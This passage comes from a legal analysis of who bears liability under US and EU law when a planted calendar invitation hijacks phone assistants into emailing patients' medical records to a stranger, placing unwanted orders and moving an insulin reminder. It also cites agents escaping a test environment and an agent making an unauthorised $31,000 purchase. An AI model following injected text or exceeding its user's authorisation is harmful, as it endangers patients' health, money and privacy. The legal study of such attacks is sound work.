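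A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on October 29, 2026, but Parliament still has to vote, Berryman (2026) noted in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, so late 2028 is the earliest realistic date. The regulation would keep the refund duty but let banks defer some refunds for up to 15 business days, as Freshfields explains. In certain cases, online platforms where a fraud started would have to reimburse the banks, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*.

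### Whether access makes every payment authorised

None of the US caps apply if the patient authorised the payment by giving the assistant access. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, an unauthorised transfer is one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the access device. A patient who lends a debit card to a cousin is fully liable for the cousin's overspending until the patient tells the bank that the cousin is no longer authorised.

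The bank will compare the assistant to the cousin. The patient chose to connect the assistant to an app with a stored card, and the bank received a valid payment request that it had no way to question. Goodwin considers the matter largely settled in the bank's favour, whether the customer hands the credentials to a human or an AI. If a court rejects the comparison because software isn't a person, the bank can argue that the patient initiated the payment with their own tool.

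The supplier's case is more sympathetic. It shipped real goods and never saw the invitation, yet if all 700 orders are disputed, it could lose $448,000 and possibly its card processing. Goodwin points out that large merchants can shift this risk by contract to the company that provides the payment agent, while small ones have less leverage to do so. Visa requires such providers to register, verify the user's instruction, apply limits that match it and keep records. It's unclear whether these rules cover an assistant that only presses the order button in an app that already holds the card.

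The patient can reply to the bank that the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and that the patient gave the card to the diary app or its supplier, not to the assistant. The bank might respond by comparing the developer to the cousin. But if that were right, any shop with a stored card could charge whatever it liked at the customer's expense, which can't be the purpose of a consumer-protection rule. The official interpretation also treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. The stranger gained the use of the card by deception but never held it, so the patient would need a court to extend the rule slightly.

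The patient's case is weakest if they keep the parcel, because $640 of test strips is useful to a diabetic and the bank will call that a benefit.

The burden of proof helps the patient because the bank must prove that a transfer was authorised (*§ 1693g. Consumer liability*, published by govinfo). PYMNTS reported from a banking conference that a bank may be able to see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (*Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). If Apple kept no record of what Siri read, the bank may be unable to find out what the user authorised. The missing record could therefore help someone get a refund for an unwanted order, even though it could defeat the hospitalised patient's injury claim.

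Credit cards have no equivalent of the cousin rule, but a cardholder is still bound by charges made by someone with apparent authority. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is unclear, at best, whether giving an AI agent access creates apparent authority, and asks what should happen if someone has compromised the agent. Chargeflow, a company that sells tools for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

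The patient has the better argument if they never requested the order and refused the parcel. Access to an app is permission to do what the user asks, and the cousin rule assumes the consumer chose to trust the person who spent the money, but the patient never chose to trust the stranger. The bank's case is stronger if the patient asked the assistant to reorder and it bought too much, because that resembles the cousin who overspends.

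Banks are trying to settle who bears an unwanted payment through their customer terms. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported one such change in November, and Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026) described similar terms at Citi, PNC and Citizens. Regulators are reportedly examining whether banks are unfairly trying to hold customers liable (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). For debit payments, no agreement can make a customer bear more of an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. A bank could still cite its terms as evidence that the customer knew what giving an agent access meant.

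The patient can remove much of the doubt about future orders by telling the bank that the assistant and the app may no longer make payments. Once the bank has that notice, the cousin rule stops protecting it. Because the incident lasted several days, a patient who called the bank after the first charge would be in a much stronger position if a second one followed.

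## Testing the claims under United States law

Banks could refund many of the $640 orders, but no bank will pay the hospital bill or get 700 medical records back from a stranger. For those losses, a patient has to sue one of the companies, or a regulator has to act. Most of the law governing such a lawsuit is state law. California's law matters most because Apple and Google are both based there, though a patient in Ohio may face different rules.

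### Section 230 and the stranger's text

A company sued over something on its platform will usually start its defense with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Judges often dismiss cases on this ground before the two sides exchange evidence, so a patient who files a badly worded complaint may never find out what Siri read.

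The closest case involves an app that Apple had let into its store. Hadona Diep and Ryumei Nagao downloaded Toast Plus, which they say was a fake built to steal cryptocurrency. *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the complaint as alleging that Diep lost about $5,000 and Nagao about $500,000. They sued Apple on ten counts. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 barred seven.

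Five of the seven claims, including negligence, were based on Apple authorising the app, failing to monitor it or failing to remove it. The judges called these "quintessential" publication decisions. The other two claims relied on state privacy laws that require reasonable security. The court rejected them because the plaintiffs hadn't explained how their injury was independent of Apple's role in monitoring other people's content, but it left open whether such claims must always fail.

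The three consumer-protection counts survived Section 230 because they were about Apple's own statements. According to the complaint, as quoted in the district court's decision (*Diep v. Apple*, N.D. Cal. 2022), Apple had described the App Store as "a safe and trusted place". Apple's terms of service didn't defeat these counts either. The Ninth Circuit accepted that such terms can limit liability for negligence or breach of contract, but not for a company's own false or misleading statements.

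Diep and Nagao hadn't yet won, because they still had to explain why each statement would mislead a reasonable consumer and show that they relied on it and lost money as a result. Their complaint didn't do this, so the court sent the case back to let them try again. The decision is non-precedential, so other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

A patient who argued that Apple should have rejected the diary app during review would very probably lose under *Diep*. A claim about Siri is different because Section 230 doesn't protect content that a company creates itself. The invitation is the stranger's content, but Apple's model selected the actions (calling the email function, placing the order and moving the reminder) and filled in the values.

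Apple would reply that the lawsuit is really about its failure to filter a stranger's text. That argument is somewhat persuasive for the emailed records, because Siri copied the address from the invitation much as an ordinary mail program might. It is less persuasive for the dose reminder, because Apple wouldn't need to read anyone's invitation to bar assistants from changing medication reminders. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's driving speed, partly because Snap could have made the product safer without altering what its users posted.

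The patient's lawyer should therefore avoid claiming that Apple ought to have blocked the invitation, even though that's the most natural complaint. The safer claim is that Apple built an assistant with too much power and too few limits. Courts have barely addressed how Section 230 applies to an assistant's actions. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that the law wouldn't protect text an AI generates, but his remark isn't binding.

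The diary developer can expect little help from Section 230. The claim against it concerns a function that it wrote.

### Whether software is a product

Product liability would give the hospitalised patient an advantage, because under strict liability a maker can owe damages for a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. But the rule applies only to products, which courts have traditionally understood to mean physical goods.

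In the leading case on AI, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot app heavily for months. She argued that the app's design was defective. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company replied that software isn't a tangible good and so can't be subject to a strict liability claim. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected that argument and let the claim proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

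That distinction would help the diary patient, whose complaint is about software moving an insulin reminder, not about any idea Siri expressed.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the Middle District of Florida allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media but had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. A function call that changes a reminder from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. seems even less like speech than a chatbot's words.

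Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that the judge dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. It is one trial judge's decision under Florida law, made when the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if judges regard AI as socially useful. This can be reconciled with *Garcia*, because a judge who calls an app a product must still decide what makes its design defective, and that test often considers whether the maker was careless.

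Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unsafe. A company whose design fails this test has usually been careless too.

California law is easier on the injured person. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff there can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Shifting that burden helps a lot when a patient has no access to Apple's engineering records. The patient must still prove that the invitation caused the change, which is the hardest part of the case.

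If the patient gets that far, they have a good design-defect claim over the dose reminder. Nobody who asks an assistant to email a report expects it to change their insulin schedule. The patient can also propose a fixed limit on what the assistant may change, a safer design that doesn't depend on a perfect model.

Suppose Apple adds that limit a month after the incident. In a California state court, the patient couldn't use the update to prove negligence, but under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) could use it to support a strict liability claim. Federal courts exclude such evidence for both purposes. The choice of where to file could therefore decide whether the jury hears about the update.

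Strict liability is also limited to injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. The $28,000 hospital bill qualifies, but the $448,000 in unwanted orders does not because it is a purely financial loss.

### Google as the maker of a component

*Garcia* is also the best guide to whether an injured Siri user could sue Google. Google asked the judge to dismiss the claims against it because it neither made nor distributed the chatbot app.

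Under the rule the judge applied, a component's maker can be liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the finished product, and the combination was defective and caused the harm.

Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app couldn't have existed without the computer chips Google supplied through its cloud service. The judge in the Middle District of Florida found these allegations sufficient. But Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. The court also distinguished an earlier case in which a company's work designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn did not count as substantial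 participation.

A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company strongly disagreed and had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". The parties settled, so nobody had to prove which account was right.

Some of the facts about Siri AI are similar, because Google collaborated on the models and hosts the one that calls functions. If Apple only used Gemini's outputs to refine its own models, Google can argue that it supplied training material rather than a component. If Bloomberg is right that Apple licensed a specially made version of Gemini, it is natural to call that model a component.

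The patient would then have to identify a defect. Google could argue that every language model sometimes follows planted text, and that Apple decided to connect this one to people's apps. That is a strong answer to the first kind of component claim. For the second kind, the patient would need evidence that Google engineers helped prepare the model for calling functions in Siri. That evidence would be in contracts and engineering documents, which the patient can obtain only if the claim survives a motion to dismiss. *Garcia* suggests that detailed allegations might be enough to survive that motion.

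The judge also let Garcia proceed on the theory that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, and routine business services don't count as substantial help. Garcia could cite internal Google reports about the dangers of the earlier model, and cloud services tailored to the start-up's needs. A diary patient would need comparable evidence. Google knew about prompt injection in general, but that falls well short of knowing that Apple was releasing a defective Siri.

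It is also unclear which product the component belongs to. Srinivasan points out that the component rule assumes somebody chose the parts in advance, while AI agents select other companies' software as they work. Apple's engineers never decided to combine Siri with this diary app, and the app's developer never chose Siri's model. The model made the combination when it picked a function on a patient's phone, so a court would probably do better to treat them as two products and judge the design of each.

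### Negligence and the stranger's crime

A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether software is a product. The patient has to show that a company owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a type of harm that the law compensates.

California's Civil Code imposes a broad duty by making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it. The companies will reply that a criminal caused the injury. California generally doesn't require anyone to protect others from a third party's crime, and its Supreme Court reaffirmed this in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). But that rule is for defendants who didn't create the danger. Apple or Google did more than fail to rescue someone, because it built the assistant that carried out the stranger's instructions.

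In the main version of the incident, the developer is in a similar position because it exposed a function that moves insulin reminders. In the screen-automation variant, it is much closer to a bystander.

A crime also doesn't excuse a company whose conduct was careless because it risked that crime. A house-sitter who leaves the front door open, for example, is partly to blame for a burglary. The 2025 calendar attacks on Gemini would help the patient prove that the companies could have foreseen this crime.

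The law is less settled on how precisely a company must foresee the harm. In *Acting with AI* (2026), Yao observes that a developer can't predict which mistake a model will make, and a user can't predict which tools it will call. If the law required either to foresee the exact mechanism, hardly anyone would be liable. Law professor Anat Lior has argued that failures of this kind are foreseeable as a class even when the individual failure is not. Yao accepts this argument for deciding whether a duty exists, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide the fault among several parties.

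That objection matters in the diary incident. Apple and the developer could both foresee that a stranger's text might redirect an assistant, but only the developer knew that moving this reminder could put someone in hospital. The developer could not see what Siri had just read, though Apple could.

Yao proposes asking where the assistant's actions departed from what the user authorised. In one example, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. Seeking access was part of the task, but the sponsorship was not. In the diary incident, the email departed from the task when the assistant used the stranger's address. The order and the reminder were outside the task from the start.

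This approach would show a jury clearly what went wrong. However, Yao's main evidence is the log of the interaction, and there may be no log for Siri AI. Courts also have not adopted the proposal.

Lior thinks a claim can succeed even if technical evidence is missing. If a self-driving car runs a red light, Lior told Axios, a court may infer fault from that without examining the car's data. The comparison only partly fits an assistant that emails 700 medical records to a stranger. Anyone can infer that something went wrong, but one company usually controls the car, while at least two companies' software took part in sending the email. Inferring that somebody was careless doesn't identify which company it was.

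The date of the incident can also change the result. In *Agentic AI Part II*, Frankfurt Kurnit predicts that conduct that seems reasonable today, such as running a fairly autonomous system with little oversight, may count as negligent once better practices are established. The firm also expects claims that vendors failed to warn about the risks of autonomous operation. Apple warned developers about injected instructions at its June 2026 conference. A warning to the patients would have helped less, because they can hardly inspect every invitation before asking about their schedule.

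### Losses that are only money

Someone who loses money through another's carelessness, without any injury or property damage, usually can't recover it by suing for negligence. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. The court worried that liability would otherwise have no sensible limit.

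The rule could bar the claims for the unwanted orders and for the developer's $35,000 in notice costs. Together these claims make up about 95% of the $511,000.

California makes an exception for certain special relationships. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a contractor whose slow renovation cost it business, even though the two had no contract. The patients could argue that an assistant works for a particular person, so the company behind it can easily foresee who will lose money. There are also only 700 patients, which addresses the concern that liability would have no limit. But the patients have contracts with Apple or Google, and California courts are reluctant to let negligence law replace what the parties agreed.

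A patient could instead bring a consumer-protection claim like the ones that survived Section 230 in *Diep*. Google's statement that Gemini requires confirmation before a purchase is more specific than Apple's description of its store as safe, so if no confirmation appeared before the orders, a patient could show exactly what was false. Showing reliance is harder, because Google made the statement in a post that few diabetics are likely to have read before buying a phone.

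Recovering the money is also difficult. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff can get back money that the defendant took but can't claim ordinary damages, and the supplier received the $640, not Google. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act does allow damages, but only to plaintiffs who qualify as consumers under it, and the Ninth Circuit found that Diep and Nagao hadn't explained why they qualified.

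The emailed records raise a different problem, because many patients will have suffered no injury and lost no money. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court let people sue in federal court over misleading credit files that TransUnion had sent to others, but not over files it had kept internal. The diary records did reach a stranger, so these patients are closer to those who were allowed to sue. How much they can recover may depend on statutes that protect medical information.

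### Blaming the machine in California

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

Under AB 316, Apple couldn't avoid liability by arguing that Siri moved the reminder by itself. But it could still argue that the stranger caused the change, that the developer should have required a confirmation, or that the patient approved a prompt. Those would be its best arguments in a prompt-injection case even without AB 316. The law would do more for a patient whose assistant made a mistake without any attacker involved.

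Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, the law doesn't specify which company loses the defence. The wording suggests that all of them do, provided each developed, modified or used the AI. The diary developer may be an exception, because it wrote a function for Siri to call but arguably didn't use Siri. The patient did use Siri, so if they fainted at the wheel and hit a cyclist, they couldn't defend against the cyclist's lawsuit by blaming an autonomous assistant. They could still argue that the accident was unforeseeable or that Apple was at fault.

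Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) advises companies in the AI supply chain to document who is responsible for what. A dated note explaining why the diary developer let an assistant change reminders could help the developer. If the developer never considered the matter, the lack of a note will help the patient.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

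Congress has not decided who pays when an AI system causes harm. According to Axios, the main federal law specifically about AI is the Take It Down Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but it has not become law. The bill would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones.

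Other proposals would override state AI laws. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed a clause in the annual defence bill that would have overridden state laws on AI risks (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress*, 2025). Congress left the clause out. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

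AB 316 is an obvious target for any future federal override because it is specifically about AI. Ordinary negligence law is a less likely target, so the hospitalised patient would probably keep most of the case even if California lost its statute, though that would depend on the wording Congress chose.

The Federal Trade Commission can already act under its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh that harm. Harm can be substantial even if it is small for each person, as long as it affects many people.

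The agency has used this power against unwanted purchases on phones. In 2014, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million, and Google at least $19 million, after children bought things inside apps without their parents' consent. The agency said Apple hadn't told parents that entering a password for one purchase allowed more purchases for 15 minutes. A court found Amazon liable in a similar case in 2016. Each company ran the payment system and had designed the approval step badly.

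The 700 supply orders have much in common with those purchases, and most patients could have done nothing to avoid them. The stranger's involvement is new, however, and the diary app may have used its own payment system, in which case the platform collected nothing. Patients also can't bring this claim themselves, because only the agency can enforce its statute. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the agency has had more trouble getting refunds directly through the courts.

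### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had broken out of their test environment. The state alleges that this was foreseeable because OpenAI's testing of dangerous models was flawed and lacked proper oversight, as Wells reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026). Bonta called the attack "one of 80 known incidents" and rejected shifting the blame to machines. The claims include public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

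Foreseeability is the issue in the lawsuit that matters most to the diary patients. Presumably nobody at OpenAI predicted the route the agents took. If the court holds that knowing of earlier incidents was enough, a patient could make the same argument by citing the 2025 attacks on Copilot and Gemini. If the court requires foresight of something close to the actual attack, the patient's case would be harder to make, though the 2027 attack is quite similar to a 2025 attack that also used a calendar invitation.

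A win for the state would not settle the patient's case. OpenAI ran the test itself, and no outsider had planted instructions, so the court won't have to decide how much a stranger's crime reduces a company's responsibility. Public nuisance law also protects the public at large, and its rules differ from those for a claim over one person's injury. The lawsuit is only weeks old, and OpenAI has said it improved safety after the summer.

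Florida's lawsuit may test the product question first. The state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that the suit has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability. An appeals court ruling in the case could confirm or undo what the judge in *Garcia* decided about software.

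### An assistant that enters without permission

In the screen-automation variant, the diary developer might want to sue Google for sending an assistant into its app uninvited. *Amazon v. Perplexity* suggests that anti-hacking law won't help much.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits, which would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a temporary ban in March 2026, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts.

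On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that an assistant is a tool, not a person. The user's browser had contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never had, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the store. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court turned down a further request from Amazon in September.

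Gemini's screen automation works in nearly the same way as Comet, through an app on the user's own phone, so the developer would probably lose a hacking claim against Google. A court might treat an agent differently if it ran on a company's servers and contacted the diary service directly, because the reasoning in the Comet case depended on how Comet was built.

The court expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims", in a passage that McCarthy quotes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Google could still use the ruling to argue that the assistant is the user's tool, so the patients emailed their own records to the stranger. But calling the assistant a tool may also help an injured patient. People often sue the makers of defective tools, and a company that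 insists it sold a tool will have trouble arguing that the assistant isn't a product.

The ruling also leaves users exposed in another way. In a comment published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where Perplexity's users stand if Perplexity isn't liable. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since relied on contract law in an amended complaint against Perplexity. It also reports that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate terms Amazon's customers have accepted.

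The diary developer could add a similar ban to its licence. The ban would bind the patients but not Google, and the developer of a small health app is unlikely to sue its patients for breaking it. The ban could still be useful as evidence, because a developer that had forbidden assistants in writing would find it easier to convince a jury that it never agreed to let one change an insulin reminder.

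### The claims from the incident

The hospitalised patient has the strongest legal claims. In the table, the OS vendor is Apple or Google, depending on the phone. How the defendants would divide a judgment among themselves is a separate matter.

| Harm | Claim | Defendant | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care, $28,000 | Defective design | OS vendor | Proving that the invitation caused the change; no appeals ruling in *Garcia* on software as a product |
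| Hospital care, $28,000 | Negligence | App developer | The model chose the change; in the variant, the developer exposed nothing |
| Hospital care, $28,000 | Defective component | Google, if the phone is Apple's | Unclear what Google supplied for Siri, and whether it was defective |
| Unwanted orders, $448,000 | Negligence | OS vendor or app developer | The rule against recovering purely financial loss |
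| Unwanted orders, $448,000 | Misleading statements about confirmations | OS vendor | Showing that patients relied on them; the supplier received the money |
| Emailed records | Negligence | OS vendor | Section 230, if the claim amounts to a failure to filter the invitation; proving compensable harm |
| Emailed records | Negligence | App developer | Patients had asked for an email; proving compensable harm |
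| Notices to users, $35,000 | Negligence or breach of contract, brought by the app developer | OS vendor | Purely financial loss; Apple's $50 cap |
| Any of these | Careless review of the diary app | Apple or Google, as owner of the app store | Section 230, as in *Diep* |

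## Testing the claims under European Union law

The hospitalised patient would have an easier case in the European Union than in California. Under a new EU directive, software is a product, and a criminal's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The directive doesn't cover the unwanted orders or the leaked records, so the patients would need contract law and data-protection law for those. The defendants may also be different companies, because Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on iPhones in the EU and Google will have to let rival assistants act in Android apps.

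### Whose assistant is on the phone

Both differences come from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must give other companies free access to the operating-system features that its own services use.

Apple wrote in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that regulators would have required it to give any assistant direct access to users' data, and control over their apps, as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple said it had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could use the same features more safely. It proposed releasing Siri AI at once and phasing in the intermediary over 18 months, but said the Commission rejected this and all its other proposals.

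The Commission replies in its *EU Citizens Q&A* that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from releasing Siri AI. It says Apple proposed no concrete solution that would comply and asked for an exemption of 18 months or more. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that no other assistant would then have "an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

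In both accounts, Apple wanted to launch Siri AI before rivals had full access, but the accounts differ on whether safety justified it. The Commission refused a request for its correspondence with Apple (*DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*), so outsiders can't judge how much the Trusted System Agent offered. Apple's Tim Cook and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke by video on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*), but the two sides' accounts still differed in August, when Lefebvre (2026) compared them in *Siri AI en Europe*. Apple's announcements through the end of September included no launch of Siri AI on European iPhones.

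Siri AI does work on Macs in the EU, presumably because the Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS but not macOS. The diary incident could therefore happen to a European patient using Siri AI on a Mac. Apple's statement would then help the patient. Apple was warning about other companies' assistants, but Siri reads the same calendar as they would, and Apple wrote that researchers had already shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal personal data and alter files without the user's consent.

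On July 16, 2026, the Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival assistants, including exposed functions and screen automation. Google must do this in Android 18, and by August 1, 2027 at the latest, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

After that, a diary user may have an operating system from Google, the OS vendor, and an assistant from a rival, the model provider. The patient's main complaint would be against the rival, whose model followed the stranger's invitation.

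Google would still have some control, because it may reserve the most sensitive features, including these two, for assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Google and independent third parties will certify the assistants, and Google must publish the final terms by May 1, 2027. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that certification restores some of the discretion an earlier draft had taken from Google. A claimant could therefore ask whether Google's standards included a test with injected instructions.

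Google could reply that the DMA allows only safeguards that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and that Google may not impose additional friction on rivals. A confirmation prompt that Android showed only for rival assistants would be hard to defend under those rules, but one that also applied to Gemini should be safer. The Commission also forbids further commercial requirements, which might prevent Google from demanding an indemnity in exchange for access.

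The diary developer can still choose which functions to expose. For screen automation, however, the Commission mentions the user's consent but not the developer's. In the variant of the incident, several companies' assistants could therefore eventually access the app without the developer's consent.

### A product liability law for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability on manufacturers of defective products. Its preamble lists operating systems, apps and AI systems as software. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, even if the user pays nothing for it, as with Siri or Gemini. A European court therefore wouldn't need to decide the question at the centre of *Garcia*.

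The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a correction moved the date forward by one day. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software.

The new law may still apply to a phone bought in 2025, because an update that substantially modifies a product counts as placing it on the market again. An update that first lets an assistant act across apps might well qualify, since it creates a danger the phone didn't have before, but a routine bug fix would not. The same reasoning applies if the diary developer adds its exposed functions in 2027. An investigator should therefore record when the patient bought the phone and when each relevant version of the operating system and the app came out.

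The patient's country also matters because the directive takes effect through national laws, which governments must have in place by December 9, 2026. In June, only about a third of the 27 member states had published even a draft, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). CMS notes in *Transposition Time* that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* follows the progress of national laws.

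A patient whose government misses the deadline can't enforce the directive directly against Apple or Google, because an EU directive doesn't by itself create duties for private companies. The patient would have to rely on the older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. The patient could also sue the government for being late, but that is slow.

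### Whether the assistant is part of the diary app

A manufacturer is also liable for components within its control. These can include a "related service", a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The directive's examples include a voice assistant that lets people control products by speaking.

Siri is therefore fairly easy to treat as part of Apple's own product. It's harder to say whether Siri becomes a component of the diary app when the developer exposes functions to it. A component is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer consents to another company connecting it, or presents it as part of the product. But making a connection technically possible doesn't count as consent, and neither does failing to prohibit one.

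Exposing a function looks a lot like providing a technical possibility. A developer who advertises "Change your insulin reminders with Siri" and ships a skill file with instructions for Siri does more than that, and might be liable for Siri's mistakes as well as the developer's own. In the variant, the developer only failed to block the assistant, so the assistant isn't a component of the developer's app.

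Under the same test, the diary app is probably not a component of the phone, since Apple and Google merely allow it in their stores. As under US law, it is better to treat the assistant and the app as two products. Each company must still consider the other's product, because a court must take into account how other products could foreseeably affect the one it is judging.

Google may be the manufacturer of a component of Siri AI. Regnier called Siri AI "powered by Google" at a press briefing, but that remark is poor evidence of what Google supplied. If Google supplied the model, it would be liable for a defect in the model that made Siri AI defective. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from Apple's design, such as Apple's decision to let the model change medication reminders.

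### Proving the hospital claim

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's preamble says that a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, and that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable. Both points fit an assistant that moves an insulin reminder because of a calendar invitation. The court would also consider the diary app's intended users, whose safety can depend on when they take a dose.

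Warnings don't make a defective product safe, and manufacturers must expect some inattention from users, so a company can't fix a dangerous design by adding a confirmation prompt that it knows people will skim. The prompt may still affect compensation, which a court can reduce or refuse if the patient's own fault contributed to the injury. Approving a clearly worded change to an insulin dose might count as fault, and so might ignoring an update that would have blocked the attack.

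The stranger's part has no such effect. Under Article 13, a manufacturer owes the full amount even if a third party's act also caused the harm, and the directive's preamble gives the example of an attacker who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. The patient must still prove that the product was defective. In the United States, companies would probably spend much of the case arguing about the stranger's share of the liability.

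Proof is less of an obstacle as well. Once a patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes the rules on evidence and the presumptions as new procedural tools. Three of the presumptions bear on the diary case:

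- A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has.
- It presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

The first presumption may not help much against Apple, because Apple can't disclose a record it never kept. The second is more promising, because an assistant that changes a dose reminder while emailing a report has obviously malfunctioned. To link the invitation to the changed reminder, the patient could rely on the third presumption and point to the other 699 users, whose assistants followed the same text. The company can rebut each presumption, perhaps with a log showing that the patient edited the reminder by hand.

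The companies' best-known defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That doesn't help much here, because the industry has known about prompt injection for years, and the defence doesn't cover a known defect that nobody could fix.

A manufacturer that could still send updates also can't excuse itself by showing that the software was safe when it was released. Suppose a new kind of injected instruction appears in March 2027 and the company doesn't respond. If an update was necessary to keep the product safe, the lack of one can be the defect. If the company does release an update, that alone doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

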